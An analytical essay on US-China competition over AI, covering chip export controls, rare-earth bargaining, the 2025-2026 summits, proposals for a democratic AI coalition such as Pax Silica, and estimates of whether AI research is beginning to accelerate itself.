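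Also in April, Washington stopped Nvidia from selling its H20 chip to China without a licence. Nvidia had designed the H20 for Chinese customers, weakening it enough to satisfy earlier rules. In July the administration announced that it would grant the licences, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said it had made the H20 part of its deal with China on magnets. The administration also lifted weeks-old restrictions on selling chip-design software to China. Beijing sped up its licences for rare earths but kept the licensing system. The United States had therefore used a control it imposed in April to get partial relief from one China imposed the same month.

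In August, Nvidia and its rival AMD agreed to give the US government 15% of their revenue from these sales. This was a charge on American companies, and China conceded nothing for it. It also raised little money, because Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over alleged security flaws in the H20 and discouraged companies from buying the chip. Nvidia sold about $50 million worth of H20s in the quarter that ended in October 2025, so the full 15% would have been about $7.5 million.

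A second confrontation followed in the autumn. On 29 September, the Commerce Department extended its blacklist to every company at least half owned by a company already on it. On 9 October, China announced that foreign companies would need its permission to export many products containing even traces of Chinese rare earths, with extra scrutiny for those meant for advanced chips. The next day, Trump threatened an extra 100% tariff.

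Trump and Xi reached a deal in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October. The United States suspended its ownership rule for a year and cut its tariffs on Chinese goods by ten percentage points. China suspended its October rules for a year but kept the licences it had introduced in April. The White House, in a *Fact Sheet* (2025), nevertheless called the deal "a massive victory" and announced that China would "effectively eliminate" its controls on rare earths and stop retaliating against American chip companies.

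In both rounds, Beijing's leverage came from rare earths, while Washington's came from tariffs and restrictions it had only recently imposed. The US lead in AI models played no visible part. China's success had limits, since Trump kept Nvidia's newest chips, the Blackwell series, out of the Busan deal.

### Why China bought few H200s

On 8 December 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25% of the proceeds. The H200 is older than the Blackwell chips, but its rated performance is more than six times that of the H20. Trump mentioned no Chinese concession, only that Xi had "responded positively". The rules that followed in January capped sales to China at half the volume sold to American customers. They also required the chips to be tested in the United States, where the government could collect its 25% as a tariff.

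Chinese customs officers reportedly told shippers that month that H200s could not enter the country. Beijing later approved some purchases, but on 20 November 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent still described a "paucity of orders", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans*. He attributed this to China's wish to build its own chips. When Alibaba buys an H200, Huawei may well lose a sale, so Beijing had a reason to discourage the purchase even if Alibaba wanted the chip.

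Chinese companies had reasons of their own to hesitate. Many could rent newer American chips abroad without paying the 25% or annoying their government. A company that built a data centre around the H200 would also depend on US permission, which Washington might withdraw as it had for the H20 in April 2025.

### Three summits in 2026

In May 2026 Trump went to Beijing, the first visit to China by an American president since 2017. He and Xi agreed to build "a constructive relationship of strategic stability", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Two days after the White House published it, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson said the two leaders had also agreed to intergovernmental talks on AI, as Xinhua reported in *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Neither side's official summary explicitly mentioned the competition over technology, as the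 think tank CSIS noted in *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*.

The American lead in models probably mattered most in this episode. It came a month after the limited release of Mythos, which Beall credits with making the stakes clear. If Mythos led Beijing to agree to talks, it did so by alarming Chinese officials, without any American offer or threat.

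The AI talks began in September as part of the regular trade negotiations. According to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*, China's Commerce Ministry said that Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng were leading the talks and that the two sides had held a first session. Xi then came to Washington, and the White House announced a channel for the two countries to warn each other about AI incidents and a further session by November. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that nobody had explained which incidents would be serious enough to report through the channel. The best-known accidents so far, including the attack on Hugging Face in July, involved American models, so the United States may have more to report than China.

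The two governments described this agreement differently. The White House said both would now call AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name, while Beijing kept calling the talks an AI dialogue. Before the summit, Trump wrote that he and China both wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is". Xi said at the White House that AI must always remain under human control, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Afterwards, a Chinese spokesperson welcomed the talks but insisted that the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

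The format favours the United States. *AI合作机制偏美方思路？*, in Singapore's Lianhe Zaobao, cites press reports that starting narrowly, with incident warnings, is closer to Washington's approach than to the broad, multilateral rules China had called for. China also got something it wanted when the two governments extended their trade truce after the visit, according to Report's *Bessent and He Lifeng discuss US-China trade relations* (2026). Neither government said the truce was exchanged for the format.

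On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). That would be a step towards the second level of Amodei's plan, though sharing methods wouldn't oblige anyone to use them. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that a week later neither government had said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert.

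In between, Washington tightened its controls, announcing the new rule on renting chips abroad on 15 November. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau in charge of export controls, said the Treasury and the National Security Council had written it. Bessent's department had therefore helped write the rule while he was preparing to discuss AI with China. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that gives a Chinese company more than a set amount of computing power, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The limit works out at about 760 H200s. Chips already installed abroad can also need a licence if their owner starts renting them out on that scale.

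China's foreign and commerce ministries both objected to the rule, but Xi met Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for the two countries to cooperate on the safety risks of AI, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Bessent said the next day that the presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in any major military operation, which goes further than the Lima statement on nuclear weapons. Neither government put this in writing after the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Trump also announced "joint guardrails" on AI without saying what they would be or when negotiations would begin, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Public reports do not make clear whether Bessent and He Lifeng held the separate session due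 by the end of November.

### Did Washington sell its leverage?

| Episode | What China gave | What the United States gave | Main source of leverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lima, November 2024 | A statement on human control of nuclear weapons | The same statement | None visible; both feared an accident |
| H20 licences, summer 2025 | Faster licences for rare earths | H20 licences and chip-design software | Rare earths for China, new chip restrictions for the US |
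| Busan truce, October 2025 | A one-year suspension of its October rare-earth rules | Lower tariffs and a one-year suspension of the ownership rule | Rare earths for China, tariffs and the ownership rule for the US |
| H200 sales, December 2025 | Nothing announced | Permission to buy, with a 25% charge | Control of chips, used to raise money |
| Beijing, May 2026 | Agreement to hold talks on AI | The same agreement | Possibly alarm at new American models |
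| Washington, September 2026 | An incident channel and further talks | The same | Probably fear of accidents |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | An unwritten understanding on military AI | The same | None visible |

Critics of the chip sales think Washington sold its best leverage before using it. In January 2026 Amodei compared the H200 decision to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea, and members of both parties in Congress introduced bills to stop such sales. Washington could have offered licences to buy H200s as part of a deal in which China agreed, for example, to test powerful models before release. It can still refuse to sell more chips, but it can't take chips back once they are in Chinese data centres.

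Supporters of the sales reply that selling chips preserves American leverage. Lutnick argued in July 2025 that the United States should sell China enough chips for its developers to become "addicted" to American technology. On this view, if they write their software for Nvidia's chips, Huawei will have fewer customers and Washington will have a supply it can cut off later. Supporters also warn that strict controls become less effective as China learns to do without American chips. Trump made this argument after Shenzhen, saying he wanted to sell China only "older chips" but that if America sold none, "they'll make them themselves".

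So far, neither side's prediction has come true. China has bought so few H200s that the United States has neither supplied it with much computing power nor made its developers dependent on American chips. Beijing seems to have understood the plan to make them dependent, which the Commerce Secretary had explained on television. Permission to buy H200s also seems to give Washington less leverage than the critics assumed, because Beijing could have had the chips just by paying for them and mostly declined.

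The claim that controls had begun to lose force is harder to accept. Bessent himself said in November that China was "probably many years behind" in chips, and America still has a very large advantage in computing power. China's protest against the rental rule also suggests that access to American chips still matters to it, although protesting takes a government little effort. If so, Washington's remaining leverage lies mainly in the newest chips, which it withheld in 2025, and in rented computing power, which it has just restricted.

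The critics have a stronger case that China got Washington to retreat easily. The block on H20 sales lasted about three months and the ownership rule about six weeks. A later promise to relax controls is worth less to Beijing if it expects to get them relaxed through pressure anyway. The rental rule is evidence against this view, since Washington imposed it during a truce and days before a summit, but it is too soon to tell whether the administration will keep it.

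Seven episodes in two years cannot establish whether a lead in AI wins concessions. They influenced one another, the governments have published only part of what they discussed, and we cannot know what China would have done under looser controls. The episodes do suggest that the two countries can reach modest understandings about AI despite chip controls, since Washington tightened the controls within weeks of both Lima and Shenzhen. They also suggest that controlling chips does not let Washington dictate terms, since China has twice used rare earths to get American restrictions removed or suspended.

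Washington has never publicly offered to relax chip controls, or threatened to tighten them, to get China to limit how fast it develops AI, so advocates of bargaining from strength can fairly say that nobody has tried their plan. Washington doesn't want to limit its own development either. "We can't pause on AI. China won't pause," Bessent said in September 2026, according to NDTV Profit's *'Iron Dome Wouldn't Matter If China Wins AI'*. Cui Fan, a professor of trade in Beijing, thinks the United States wants to manage the risks jointly while keeping its technological advantage, according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). The 2026 summits fit that description. Bessent may be right that China would refuse to pause, but his government hasn't publicly made an offer that would test his claim, and Chinese officials can now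 quote him as evidence that the United States won't pause either.

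## What would a coalition of democracies do with the lead?

Unlike a deal with China, a coalition of democracies could start forming without Beijing's agreement. Amodei proposed such a coalition in *Machines of Loving Grace* in October 2024, almost two years before he wrote about pacing. He called it an "entente strategy", after the title of a forthcoming paper from RAND, an American research institute.

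The democracies would first secure their own supply of chips and chipmaking machines, keep both from their rivals for as long as they can, and build AI quickly. This should give them a clear advantage in what Amodei calls powerful AI, meaning AI that can do science and engineering at an expert's level. They would use some of that advantage to achieve military superiority and put pressure on their rivals. They would also offer a share of AI's benefits, such as new medicines and faster growth, to any country that supports the coalition's efforts to promote democracy. As more countries accept, the ones outside become more isolated and face a stronger opponent.

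Amodei expects that even the coalition's worst adversaries will eventually do better by joining than by competing. He doesn't name China in that passage, but no other adversary is close to the frontier. China would give up competing with the democracies, and in return it would receive all the benefits of joining and avoid fighting a superior enemy. This differs from the arms-control deals discussed earlier because the democracies would accept no limits on themselves.

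The advantage may be temporary at first. If the democracies make it durable, Amodei hopes for an "eternal 1991", after the year the Soviet Union broke up and liberal democracy seemed to have no serious rival left. He admits that that moment did not last, and says that repeating it would take "extraordinarily wise decisions" about when to offer rewards and when to apply pressure. He doesn't explain how a temporary advantage becomes a durable one. The Soviet Union collapsed largely for internal reasons, and a coalition a year ahead of China can't count on China doing the same.

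He does hope that AI will weaken autocracies from within. Democracies could use it to provide information that censors cannot block, and dissidents everywhere could carry an AI adviser as skilled as Srđa Popović, who helped overthrow Slobodan Milošević in Serbia. Corr (2025), in *Amodei’s AI Plan To Democratize China*, welcomed the idea and added that Beijing should get the benefits only if it stops its aggression against Taiwan and other neighbours.

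A Chinese leader has little reason to accept such an offer. He would have to stop developing AI that can compete with the coalition's, and the coalition would then use its better AI to help his citizens replace him. Aschenbrenner's plan at least promised not to interfere in China's affairs. The coalition might still work without China by protecting its members and attracting most other countries, but it would then be containing its main rival indefinitely.

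### The 2026 version

In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei wrote that members of such a coalition would trade chips and chipmaking machines freely with each other and together deny them to adversaries. They would adopt compatible rules against the most serious dangers of AI, spread its benefits faster (for example, by aligning how they approve new drugs) and use AI to defend each other. They would also refuse to use AI for repression and help each other cope with lost jobs.

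The coalition would start with democracies and then admit less like-minded countries that agree to meet its standards. A monarchy could presumably join if it gave up AI-powered repression. Amodei would like the whole world to join eventually, but he also wants the coalition to be able to "contain and outcompete" governments that stay repressive.

He says little about who would make the decisions. Each country would keep full authority over its own affairs, but the frontier models belong to American companies. The Japanese government could decide how Japanese hospitals use Claude, but would have no vote on whether Anthropic trains a more powerful successor or whom the American armed forces use it against.

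The military side of the plan is also uncertain. Amodei thinks that a country with powerful AI facing one that is three years behind could be like Second World War Marines facing medieval swordsmen. If effective compute grows about thirteenfold a year, as in the formula given earlier, a three-year lead without feedback would take about 2,200 times China's compute (13 × 13 × 13). The 24-month lead that Anthropic hopes for by 2028 would still be a year short. A smaller lead could still matter in a war, but Amodei doesn't say how small it could be.

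### What the coalition could share

Sharing the benefits of AI could mean giving other countries money, access to models, chips, or a say in decisions.

Money is the simplest benefit to share. The coalition could tax AI companies' profits and pay each member a portion every year, which would give members a reason to keep cooperating. Recipients could spend the money on whatever they need most, but a corrupt government could steal it, and a hostile one could buy weapons or Chinese chips. The payments would also depend on American politics. The United States closed USAID, its main foreign aid agency, in 2025, so few governments would plan their budgets around annual payments from Washington.

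Access to models is easier to control. A company that runs a model on its own servers and sells access over the internet can watch for misuse, refuse dangerous requests and cut off a customer within minutes, though it can't entirely prevent distillation. The ease of cutting off access is a drawback for a country that relies on the model. In March 2025 the United States stopped sharing intelligence with Ukraine for about a week while pressing it to negotiate with Russia. A government whose hospitals and tax offices ran on American AI would have to consider whether it could be cut off in a similar way.

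Chips give a country more independence. Once they are in its data centres, it can run any model on them, including a Chinese one. It can keep using them for years after a quarrel with the United States, though the United States could refuse to sell it newer ones. The country could also rent the chips to Chinese companies, as data centres in Malaysia and Singapore have done. Giving it a copy of a frontier model would be more generous still, and the coalition could never take the copy back.

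A say in decisions would make coalition members partners, and the United States once promised an ally such a say. In the Quebec Agreement of August 1943, Franklin Roosevelt and Winston Churchill agreed that neither country would use the atomic bomb against anyone else without the other's consent. Britain sent scientists to the American bomb project and gave its consent in July 1945. But in August 1946 the United States passed a law that ended the sharing of nuclear secrets with all countries, including Britain. Many members of Congress didn't know about the agreement because it was secret. Britain gave up its veto in 1948, tested its own bomb in 1952, and regained close cooperation only in 1958, after it had shown that it could build a hydrogen bomb.

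The benefits that are easiest to withdraw are the best for rewarding cooperation, but a cautious government will least want to depend on them. Suppose, for illustration, that American AI would add 3% to a country's annual output and Chinese AI would add 2%. Joining the coalition is then worth only the 1% difference. If a sudden cut-off would reduce the country's output for a year by 10%, and it puts the chance of one at 10% each year, the expected loss is also 1%, so it gains nothing by joining.

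A larger lead would make American AI more valuable compared with Chinese AI, which would give countries a stronger reason to join the coalition. It wouldn't make the US any less likely to cut off their access. To reduce that risk, the coalition would need rules that the US can't easily break, or other members that could withhold something in return.

### Atoms for Peace

Amodei briefly compares his offer to Atoms for Peace, which Dwight Eisenhower announced at the United Nations on 8 December 1953. Eisenhower proposed that the nuclear powers give some of their uranium and other nuclear material to an international agency, which would distribute it for medicine, farming and electricity generation. Like Amodei, he thought that the side with more could gain by sharing. Two days after the speech, he wrote in his diary that the United States could give two or three times as much as the Soviet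 Union and still improve its relative position.

The International Atomic Energy Agency opened in 1957, but it never became the bank for nuclear material that Eisenhower had described. Most of the help went directly from the United States to around 40 countries, as research reactors, fuel and training. In return, the recipients promised to use what they got only for peaceful purposes. The United States also published thousands of previously secret papers.

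India made such a promise when Canada agreed in 1956 to build it a research reactor near Bombay. The United States supplied heavy water to run it, and neither supplier secured a right to inspect the reactor. India then built its own plant to extract plutonium from the used fuel, drawing on methods the Americans had published. On 18 May 1974 it exploded a nuclear device made with plutonium from the Canadian reactor. The Indian government called the explosion "peaceful" and said it had kept its promise. Canada ended its nuclear cooperation with India but couldn't take back the reactor, which India ran until 2010.

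By then most countries had agreed to a stricter bargain. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which came into force in 1970, countries without nuclear weapons promise never to acquire them and to let inspectors check. In return, they have a right to civilian nuclear technology, and the five recognised nuclear powers promise to negotiate towards disarmament. India refused to sign because the treaty permanently allowed some countries to have nuclear weapons and barred the rest. Almost every other country did sign, and only nine have nuclear weapons today.

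That record suggests that a coalition could persuade many countries to give up a dangerous technology in exchange for its benefits. But the civilian help was probably not the main reason countries agreed. West Germany and Japan had American protection, and in the 1970s Washington pressed South Korea and Taiwan hard to end their weapons programmes. The five nuclear powers have also not disarmed, and many of the other members resent this. A coalition that asked countries to stop developing frontier AI while its own companies kept developing it could expect the same complaint.

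AI is harder to share safely than nuclear technology in one way. Inspectors can measure how enriched a country's uranium is, and the fuel for most power reactors is enriched far too little for a bomb. AI models have no such dividing line, because the abilities that help a scientist design a drug can also help design a poison. But providing access over the internet avoids the problem Canada had, because the company keeps the model and can cut off access, while exporting chips recreates that problem.

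A recipient's government can also change. In 1967 Iran started up a research reactor supplied by the United States, with fuel enriched enough for a bomb. Iran's ruler, the Shah, was an American ally, but a revolution overthrew him in 1979. Amodei wants his coalition to expand to less like-minded countries, so it would have to decide what it can safely install in a country whose next government may be an enemy.

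### Pax Silica and the American export programme

The United States has two programmes that resemble parts of Amodei's plan. One is Pax Silica, which the State Department launched in December 2025 to secure the supply of everything AI needs, from minerals to data centres. Seven countries signed its founding declaration at the launch, and it had 25 signatories by August 2026, according to *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026), a timeline from the Washington think tank ITIF. Lists differ slightly, partly because the Netherlands takes part without having signed.

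The founding declaration, printed in NE Global's *U.S. launches "Pax Silica" initiative to unleash AI potential*, is not legally binding. The signatories say they will "endeavor" to give trusted partners access to AI technology, including frontier models. They also see a need to coordinate how they protect sensitive technology from "countries or entities of concern". They don't mention democracy or human rights.

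Members do get some practical benefits. An Emirati minister said his country would get faster US approval for its investments in the United States, according to The National's *UAE joins US-led Pax Silica to boost AI goals* (2026). The United States has announced plans to put $250 million into a group of investors in energy and minerals. Another scheme, Pax Pass, would speed members' AI goods through Panama, according to The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026).

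In June 2026, 35 countries signed a separate statement on AI under the same initiative. They committed to policies that favour growth over strict regulation, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026). Amodei wanted members to regulate the dangers of AI together, so the existing group's approach differs from his proposal on this point.

Ten members went a little further in San Francisco on 15 November 2026. They agreed on which technologies and infrastructure they need to protect and proposed five working groups, according to the text in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026). They did not take on any specific duty to restrict exports, and none of them was an EU country.

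The other programme promotes American AI abroad. Under the International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026), companies form groups that can each supply a complete package of hardware, data systems, models, security and applications. An American company must lead each group. At least 51% of the hardware's value should normally be American, and Americans must normally own and control at least 51% of the company behind the models. Chinese-controlled companies can't be members.

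In November the Commerce Department chose 33 groups, led by 19 companies including Microsoft and IBM, from those that had proposed packages in 78 applications, according to Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs Selected*. A second route, for groups formed for a particular foreign deal, was due to open on 30 November. American officials help the chosen companies find buyers, and the companies get priority when they apply for export licences or government finance, but the government guarantees neither. Foreign countries get a list of packages they can buy.

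| | Coalition proposed by Amodei | Pax Silica | American export programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who takes part? | Democracies first, then others that meet its standards | At least 25 signatories, including India, the EU, Qatar and the UAE | 33 groups of companies, which sell to foreign governments and businesses |
| What must they do? | Deny chips to adversaries, regulate dangers, defend each other, reject repression | Nothing legally binding | Sellers must meet ownership and content rules; buyers must pay and obey export controls |
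| What do they get? | Chips, defence and a share of AI's benefits | Closer access to American technology and investment, and joint projects | Sellers get official support; buyers get American AI |
| Must members or buyers be democracies? | At first | No | No |

Membership of Pax Silica depends more on what a country can contribute than on whether it is a democracy. Qatar and the UAE are monarchies with money and cheap energy, Kazakhstan is an authoritarian state with minerals, and Panama has its canal. The National reported that Jacob Helberg, the American official in charge, has called it a "real coalition of capabilities". Most members are democracies, but so are most countries with advanced technology industries. Taiwan is a democracy and makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, yet it is only an observer, probably because few members officially recognise it as a state.

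Choosing members this way makes sense for a supply chain, which needs minerals and electricity wherever they are. It makes less sense if the purpose is to keep powerful AI from autocrats. The UAE could receive some of the most advanced American chips, and nothing in the Pax Silica declarations would stop it from using them to watch its own citizens. Washington could prohibit this in individual export licences, but the safeguard would then depend on American policy and could disappear if that policy changed.

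### Would other countries want to join?

The U.S. Department of Commerce calls its list of export packages a "menu" for foreign buyers. Amodei objects to treating AI mainly as a product to spread worldwide, because he expects it to reshape military power. Treating allies as customers also gives them little reason to make sacrifices for the United States. The Netherlands gives up sales to China when it stops ASML from exporting its best machines there, and that is a lot to ask if all it gets in return is the chance to buy American AI.

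Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) argue in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* that Washington should use the programme as a tool of foreign policy instead of approving deals that companies would make anyway. The programme's rules do favour packages for countries that are choosing between American and Chinese technology. In exceptional cases, they also let a foreign company supply the hardware or models, but only for its own country's package. Defenders of this commercial approach can reply that buyers get useful technology without joining an alliance, and that companies have to treat their customers well to keep them.

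Distrust of the United States is a more serious obstacle. On the day that Singapore signed the San Francisco declaration, Washington announced its new rule on renting chips. The rule also requires licences to export advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, according to IT之家's *美国推动全栈 AI / SI 技术出海*. Washington has a good reason, because Chinese companies rent chips in the region, but Singapore isn't exempt even though it is a founding member of Pax Silica. The rule also formally withdrew a January 2025 rule in which the Biden administration gave 18 close allies almost unlimited access to chips while setting limits for others, including Poland and Israel. A government planning a data centre that will take years to build can't rely on rules that change this often.

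The Philippines, which is to host an industrial zone under Pax Silica, had a different worry. In May 2026 Joshua Bingcang, who heads the government agency responsible for the site, said the United States had asked for American law to apply there and for its staff to have diplomatic immunity, and that his government had refused. Helberg denied asking for immunity and said he only wanted legal certainty for investors.

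Some critics reject dividing the world this way. Current Affairs mocks Amodei's view as one in which good democracies must stop bad autocracies, even though the strongest democracy had just invaded another country. The physicist Max Tegmark instead argues in *The AGI Entente Delusion* that the plan would harm American national security.

Supporters of a coalition can answer that allies don't have to trust Washington completely, because Washington needs them too. It can't maintain its lead without Dutch chipmaking machines, Taiwanese factories and South Korean memory. These countries could demand a say in how the coalition uses AI in exchange for continuing to restrict their own exports. Britain similarly regained its nuclear partnership by having something the Americans valued. The argument is weaker for countries like the Philippines, which offer minerals and land that Washington could find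 elsewhere.

China can also offer cheaper terms. Its open-weight models are free, and a country can keep using them even if relations with Beijing go bad. The American reply is that free models still need chips, and China has too few to supply both itself and the rest of the world. American companies can also offer better models and host them for customers who have no data centres. But a country can buy American chips and run Chinese models on them. With an American lead of seven months, a country that turns down the coalition can expect to download a model about as good as today's American ones by the middle of next year.

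Many countries will therefore try to deal with both sides. Asia Society's *ASEAN Hedges with Pax Silica* (2026) describes Southeast Asian countries doing this. Singapore and Kazakhstan belong to both Pax Silica and China's World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. This doesn't have to ruin a group that manages supply chains, but it would be a serious problem for Amodei's coalition, which is supposed to put countries that stay outside at a growing disadvantage.

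### An open coalition led by Europe

European countries could try another kind of coalition, in which membership depends on following common rules rather than siding with Washington. A possible model is CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva that 12 European countries founded in 1954. Its members pay according to their national income, each has one vote on its council, and they share the results. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, made the comparison in February 2025, when she announced a €20 billion fund for very large AI data centres.

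A coalition along these lines would pool its members' computing power, train its own models and give every member the same access to them. Any country could join if it paid its share, accepted inspections of its large data centres and agreed not to use AI for repression. Middle-sized countries would get a vote, which neither American programme offers them. They would also have less to fear from a change of US president.

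The main drawback is that their models would probably be worse. If the members had a twentieth of the leading American companies' compute, by the same formula they would be about 14 months behind the American frontier, which is further behind than China is now. They could narrow the gap by building on open-weight models, including Chinese ones, but they would then depend on what others chose to publish. Many members would probably want American AI as well, and the EU has, for now, joined the American group. According to the European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026), the EU joined to advance AI and supply chain security.

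An open coalition would also have to decide what to do if China applied. If Beijing accepted the inspections and the ban on repression, refusing it would turn the group into another anti-Chinese alliance. Admitting it might mean sharing chips and chipmaking machines that the United States has spent four years trying to keep from China. The Europeans could give China access to the shared models and hold back the machines. Even if the coalition's members agreed to sell the machines, Washington would have a way to block sales of ASML's most advanced ones, because they depend on a light source made in San Diego.

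## What would lasting American dominance require?

Some advocates hope for a lead so large that the United States would depend neither on a deal with China, which works only while both governments keep to it, nor on a coalition, which works only while its members stay. They usually call this dominance, but they mean quite different things by it.

In January 2025, a week after DeepSeek released a model that rivalled one of OpenAI's, Amodei described two worlds possible by 2026 or 2027 in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. He expected that building AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would take millions of chips. If China could get that many, the world would be bipolar, with both the United States and China having such AI. If it couldn't, the world would be unipolar for at least a while, and only the United States and its allies would have it. Amodei said it was unclear how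 long this would last, but he thought that because AI can help make better AI, a temporary lead "could be parlayed into a durable advantage". In a footnote he added that China should still get the benefits of AI in science, medicine and quality of life, and that he wanted only to keep authoritarian countries from achieving military dominance.

Amodei doesn't think a bipolar world would stay balanced. Even with equal AI, he expects China to put more talent and money into military applications and use its larger industrial base to lead in everything else. He thinks the United States needs better AI partly to offset China's existing advantages. Neither of his worlds had arrived by December 2026, because nobody had yet built the AI he described.

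The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) opens with a statement from Trump that the country must "achieve and maintain unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". According to the plan, whoever has the largest "AI ecosystem" will set the world's standards and collect the economic and military benefits. Most of the plan is about making AI easier to build in the United States and getting other countries to use American chips, models and applications. The White House's online summary speaks of turning the present advantage into "an enduring global alliance". Neither document gives a figure for how far ahead America should be, or claims that the country could dictate to China.

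Aschenbrenner (2024) argues that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that even a lead of months could be enough. He compares this advantage to the one in the 1991 Gulf War, in which an American-led coalition defeated one of the world's largest armies in six weeks and lost about 300 soldiers. He puts the coalition's technological lead over Iraq at 20 to 30 years.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom called this kind of superiority a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead in technology and anything else that matters that is large enough for its holder to dominate the whole world. According to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Decisive strategic advantage*, dominating others may be much harder than threatening to destroy them, because the winner might have to be safe from every present and future attack.

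In the 1990s the United States had much of what the Action Plan is meant to achieve, and the world was unipolar by most definitions. American companies led in software and American forces had no equal. Yet Washington couldn't have disarmed Russia. In 1994 it considered bombing North Korea's nuclear reactor but settled for a deal, partly because a war would have exposed Seoul to thousands of North Korean artillery pieces. North Korea tested its first nuclear bomb in 2006. Aschenbrenner is therefore predicting far more power than the United States had at its peak.

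### What a lead in months is worth

The faster models improve, the further ahead a lead of a given length puts American models. Anthropic's *When AI Builds Itself* (2026) reported that the length of the tasks AI can complete on its own was doubling every four months, compared with every seven months a year earlier. Anthropic's Opus 3 could handle tasks of about four minutes in 2024, and its Opus 4.6 could handle tasks of about 12 hours in 2026.

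If the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every four months, a country with a lead of m months has models that can complete tasks 2^(m/4) times as long as its rival's models can. The same lead gave a much smaller advantage when task length doubled more slowly.

| American lead | Factor if task length doubles every 4 months | Factor if it doubles every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 2 | 1.5 |
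| 7 months | 3.4 | 2 |
| 12 months | 8 | 3.3 |
| 24 months | 64 | 11 |

With the 24-month lead that Anthropic hopes for, American models could complete tasks 64 times as long as Chinese ones could. That would not make American AI 64 times as useful, let alone make the United States 64 times as powerful. If the best American model can do a job that takes a skilled person 64 hours, and the best Chinese model can do only a one-hour job, a Chinese engineer can often split the long job into short ones and check each result, which is slow and expensive but works. Some jobs don't split well, such as finding a way through a carefully defended computer network. The Chinese model may fail at those altogether, in which case the lead is worth more than it appears from the table.

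These measurements also usually require a model to succeed only half the time, which is good enough for drafting a computer program but too low for a missile defence system. Task length also doesn't measure how many copies of a model a country can run, which depends on its chips, or what the country can build with the results. In 2024 Chinese shipyards built more than half of the world's commercial ships by tonnage, and American shipyards built about 0.1%. A better model could help design a better American frigate, but shipyard workers would still have to build it.

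### Whether AI research already sustains its own acceleration

The case for lasting dominance depends on the lead compounding, as Amodei assumes in his remark about a durable advantage. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) explain how to check whether AI research has begun to speed itself up. They call an acceleration self-sustaining if it would continue even if a company hired no more researchers and bought no more chips.

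Their test multiplies three quantities:

1. How much more efficient a company's algorithms become when it puts more effort into research.
2. How much more research it gets done when its models improve.
3. How much its models improve when its algorithms become more efficient.

If the product is above 1, each improvement leads to enough further improvement for progress to keep speeding up. If it is below 1, progress slows unless the company keeps adding people or chips.

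Cunningham and colleagues put the first quantity at 1, because research effort and algorithmic efficiency have both roughly tripled every year. They put the third at 6.5, because a model gains about 6.5 points on Epoch AI's capabilities index each time its effective compute grows by a factor of 2.7. The second quantity must then be more than 1 divided by 6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra point on the index has to make research about 15% more productive.

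Cunningham and colleagues then roughly estimated the actual figure. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies found no clear productivity gain from using AI in engineering. Anthropic's staff have since reported that Claude makes them about four times as productive, which is a gain of 9% per point over those 16 points. To reach the threshold, they would have had to become roughly ten times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is probably too high. A survey of technical workers by METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, found gains of 1.4 to 2 times, or only 2% to 4% per point.

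On these numbers, AI research had not begun to sustain its own acceleration. But the threshold depends heavily on how fast algorithms are improving, and the researchers list estimates for the best models ranging from 2.5 times to ten times a year. The threshold rises to 18% at 2.5 times and falls to about 7% at ten times, in which case the 9% estimated from Anthropic's staff would be above it. Two of the researchers described their calibration as "very loose" in a July note for METR (2026) and wrote that they couldn't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

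The feedback also seems to be getting stronger. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run AI coders had grown 100-fold in six months. An OpenAI chart reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison (2026) shows that the company's median researcher went from spending almost nothing on coding agents in February to about $600 a day in late August. Both figures measure how much AI the researchers used, not how much more they discovered.

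A self-sustaining acceleration in AI progress would make each month of the US lead worth more. Cunningham and colleagues warn that small differences in technical skill could then become large differences in power between companies or countries. The United States would have an enormous advantage for as long as its own progress kept speeding up, but China would start to close the gap once that progress slowed.

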